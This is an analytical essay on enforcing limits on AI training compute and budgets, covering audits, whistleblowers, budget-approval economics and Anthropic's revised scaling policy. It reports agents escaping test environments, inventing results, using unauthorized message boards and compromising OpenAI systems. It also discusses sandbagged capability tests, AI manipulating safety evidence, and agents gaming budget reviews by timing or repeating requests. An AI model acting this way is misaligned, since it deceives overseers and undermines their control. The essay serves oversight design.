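Work done before a limit takes effect is difficult to prevent because it is legal at the time. The AI Futures Project considers stockpiled data one of the main weaknesses of a temporary pause. A company with a stockpile still couldn't train a frontier model during the pause, so the data would mostly help it catch up afterwards. A government could count work towards a limit from the day it announced the limit, but companies that saw the announcement coming would start earlier.

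A company could also distort the tests that a regulator uses to set the limit. The AI Futures Project wants governments to tighten its proposed compute shares as models improve, which would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. The Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

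### Auditors and whistleblowers

Most of these remedies depend on someone outside the company seeing what happens inside it. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same kind of access as a privileged employee, so they could check whether compute labelled as customer service really served customers. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

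Outside audits of AI companies have begun, but not to check limits on compute. METR piloted an outside audit in February and March. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could redact private details and could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions.

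Auditors checking a legal limit would need the right to enter a company and publish what they found, because a company breaking the limit would be the most likely to withdraw from the audit.

A company could circumvent a compute limit by moving research outside the scope of an audit. An auditor who saw only one week or one cluster could miss it. The investigation of the July incident had a similarly narrow scope. METR and Redwood Research took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. But the agreement covered only the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13. The agents had used unauthorized message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

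According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and invented results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. Similar access would help an auditor find out whether a model had learned from data the company never declared.

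Nobody has tested whistleblower protection as a way to enforce a compute limit. It could work well against relabelling or a sham split, because many employees would probably have to know about it. But that advantage may shrink as research agents take over the work, because fewer employees would know enough to report a violation.

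## Who can raise the limit, and will they keep to it?

How well a limit on AI training holds depends on the procedure for raising it. People who gain from a run will often have a sound financial reason to extend its budget, even if the run should never have started. Giving the decision to someone with no stake in the run helps, but this takes time, and human reviewers would struggle to check thousands of requests from AI agents. Companies' promises to halt dangerous development are similarly weak because a company can rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

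### Why a funder keeps paying for a bad project

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that a spender who expects to be bailed out has a "soft budget constraint". State firms in socialist economies knew that the government would cover their losses, so they gave little attention to profit.

Economists mostly blamed politics, such as governments' wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder interested only in profit can behave the same way. In its model, a bank can't tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. Good projects finish quickly, while poor ones need a second loan. By the time the bank can tell them apart, the first loan is spent, so it compares only the second loan with what the finished project would pay. It may therefore refinance a project it would have rejected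 at the start had it known the project was poor. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can foresee this, so they apply for the first loan.

This research is about banks and planned economies, so it applies to AI training only by analogy, but the arithmetic transfers easily. Suppose a training run has used $9 million of a $10 million cap and needs $3 million more to produce a model worth $5 million. If the owner stops, the $9 million is lost. If the owner raises the cap by $2 million and finishes, the project costs $12 million and loses $7 million. The owner therefore raises the cap, because finishing loses $2 million less than stopping.

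Finishing is the better choice by then, so the owner isn't spending more just because so much has already been spent. The mistake was starting the run. If the owner had learned the full cost before spending reached $7 million, stopping would have been better, because the remaining cost would have exceeded the model's $5 million value. A team that expects an overrun therefore has a reason to keep quiet until spending passes $7 million.

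An agent that can see its balance, as Meng and colleagues' agents can, could plan the same way. If it expected an extension, it could start an overambitious run and ask for more money when the run was nearly finished. The RSIGym budgets were fixed for each run, so those experiments don't show whether agents would do this.

The owner may also face the same choice several times. If the extra $3 million isn't enough and the run needs another $3 million, finishing still looks worthwhile. After four such extensions, the owner would have spent $21 million on a model worth $5 million. Saved checkpoints prolong the temptation, because the team can ask again next month to resume a stopped run.

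A company worried only about its bill may be right to raise the cap. A cap meant to limit dangerous capability is different because the owner's calculation leaves out harm to other people. If finishing the model would cause an expected $4 million of such harm, society would be better off if the run stopped, but the owner would still gain $2 million by finishing it.

Whole companies might expect a rescue too. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that administration officials ruled out a financial backstop for AI companies in November 2025, after comments by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the question of a federal bailout. Such a refusal is easier to make before a company is in trouble. The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model would also like to promise never to refinance a poor project, but it has a reason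 to break that promise once it has made the first loan.

### Ways to make a refusal believable

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between lenders. If the first bank has nothing left to lend, the project needs a second bank, which will want a share of the proceeds. The first bank then has less reason to work on improving the project, so the finished project is worth less and may no longer justify a second loan. Entrepreneurs with poor projects expect a refusal and don't apply. But good projects that take a long time also lose funding, so the system favors quick returns.

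A company could copy part of this by barring the manager who approves a run from extending it. The table lists other ways to enforce a limit.

| Method | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by people who don't gain from the run | The decision-maker has no financial reason to agree | Outsiders know less about the project and need time to learn |
| Separate people for requests and approvals | A team or agent can't extend its own budget | More delay, and both sides may still want the run to continue |
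| Automatic stop | Work ends unless someone decides to continue it | Unfinished work may be lost |
| Waiting period | There is time to check the forecast and consult others | Chips may stand idle while rivals continue |
| Increase only after a safety case | The team must show that more training is safe | The evidence is expensive and may be inconclusive |

Separating requests from approvals is probably enough to prevent most unexpected bills, since a finance manager has good reason to question a team's overspending. It is much weaker as a limit on capability, because the manager works for the company that will profit from the model.

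Whoever approves a higher limit should be independent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what independence might require. When the company's risk reports need outside review, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, which would be a long time to hold up a training run. They have no power to stop development, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it goes ahead.

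An automatic stop that shuts down the agent as well as the training may discard the strategies the agent has learned and its unfinished plans. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out this risk and recommends software that predicts an overrun and intervenes before the budget is exhausted. An early warning would also help the owner in the $12 million example, if it came before the run had spent $7 million. But an automatic stop has little effect if the same team can restart the run a minute later.

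If other projects can use the chips during a waiting period, the company mainly loses time. Otherwise, keeping 1,000 chips idle for 14 days at $2.35 per chip per hour would cost about $790,000.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If each budget increase depended on one, the team would have to show that further training was acceptable, rather than the reviewer having to prove that it was dangerous. Google DeepMind already has a similar rule for models that pass its threshold for automating AI research. It releases such a model, or uses it internally on a large scale, only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The rule doesn't require approval for each increase in the training budget.

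### Can people review thousands of requests?

Human approval may become a formality when agents file most of the requests. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform asked for more money once a week and a person spent 15 minutes on each request, the reviews would take 7,500 hours a week, which is full-time work for almost 190 people. Reviewers with less time would probably rely on the agent's own summary.

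Those summaries may be too optimistic. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can estimate the budget they need, found that single-figure estimates were systematically optimistic and often changed between an agent's first turn and later ones. It proposes that agents estimate a range and update it as they work. A range would at least show a reviewer how uncertain the forecast was.

A company could also use an agent's record to correct its forecasts. If the agent's projects usually cost 1.7 times its estimate, the reviewer should treat a request for $3 million as a request for $5.1 million. At that figure, finishing a $5 million model in the earlier example would be a bad investment. The correction works only if the agent's future errors resemble its past ones, and an agent that knew about it could ask for less at first.

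An agent may also get a bad request approved by repeating it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a bad request 10% of the time. An agent that submits the same request to seven reviewers, who decide independently, has a 52% chance of getting the money. Reviewers should therefore see earlier refusals, and an agent should need new evidence to ask again.

No review process is perfect, so it makes sense to limit the total that reviewers can approve. If all extensions came out of a fixed monthly pool, a persuasive agent could take money from better projects but couldn't raise the total. Human reviewers would decide how to divide the pool, and enlarging it would require a slower procedure with independent approval. However, a valuable project might have to wait if the pool ran out.

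Reviewers need to check the evidence in a safety case even more carefully than a cost forecast. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. It recommends that assessors then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A reviewer can't do that by reading only what the agent wrote, and would need records and tests outside the agent's control.

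### What companies say about halting development

Company safety policies rarely mention budgets, but many describe conditions for stopping development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025 and found such conditions in eight: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither kind.

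Most of these conditions depend on a dangerous capability or risk that the company can't adequately control. Meta, for example, said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a potentially catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. G42 would pause if it couldn't protect a model well enough from theft. NVIDIA's policy was much vaguer and mentioned only mechanisms to pause development when necessary.

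A capability threshold could be a better trigger than a budget because it relates more directly to the danger, but people can more easily dispute whether a model has crossed it. The company usually settles such disputes itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

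When OpenAI found signs of critical hacking ability in Astra in August 2026, it restricted work on the model but didn't stop all training. Because the signs were preliminary, this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its policy, but it illustrates how much can depend on the company's interpretation of an uncertain test.

The law adds some outside pressure. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them choose many of the frameworks' details.

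### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *TIME*.

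Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Government action had been slow, and one company might be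 unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of protection against theft was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research group GovAI, reports this as another justification for the change.

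Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That delay would last only until the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic also says it will delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Both conditions require it to judge its competitors, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so.

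The critics mainly complain that Anthropic had presented its old promise as firm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never had any faith in the policy.

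Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

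The policy's earlier versions partly support Karnofsky. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise had become much easier to escape well before Anthropic dropped it.

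Anthropic had also changed other requirements as they became relevant. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and described the revision as minor. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one.

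Anthropic may not have moved the thresholds to avoid stopping, and it published a risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway. But these changes show why someone outside the company needs to approve changes to a limit. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company publishes every change, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a commitment.

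Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some unreleased models and explain why the company decided to proceed. The reports still depend largely on Anthropic's self-assessment, and Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

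Later revisions gave outsiders slightly more influence. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Another revision that month clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Anthropic did so when it delayed its next large training run in November, but it can also decide for itself when to end the delay.
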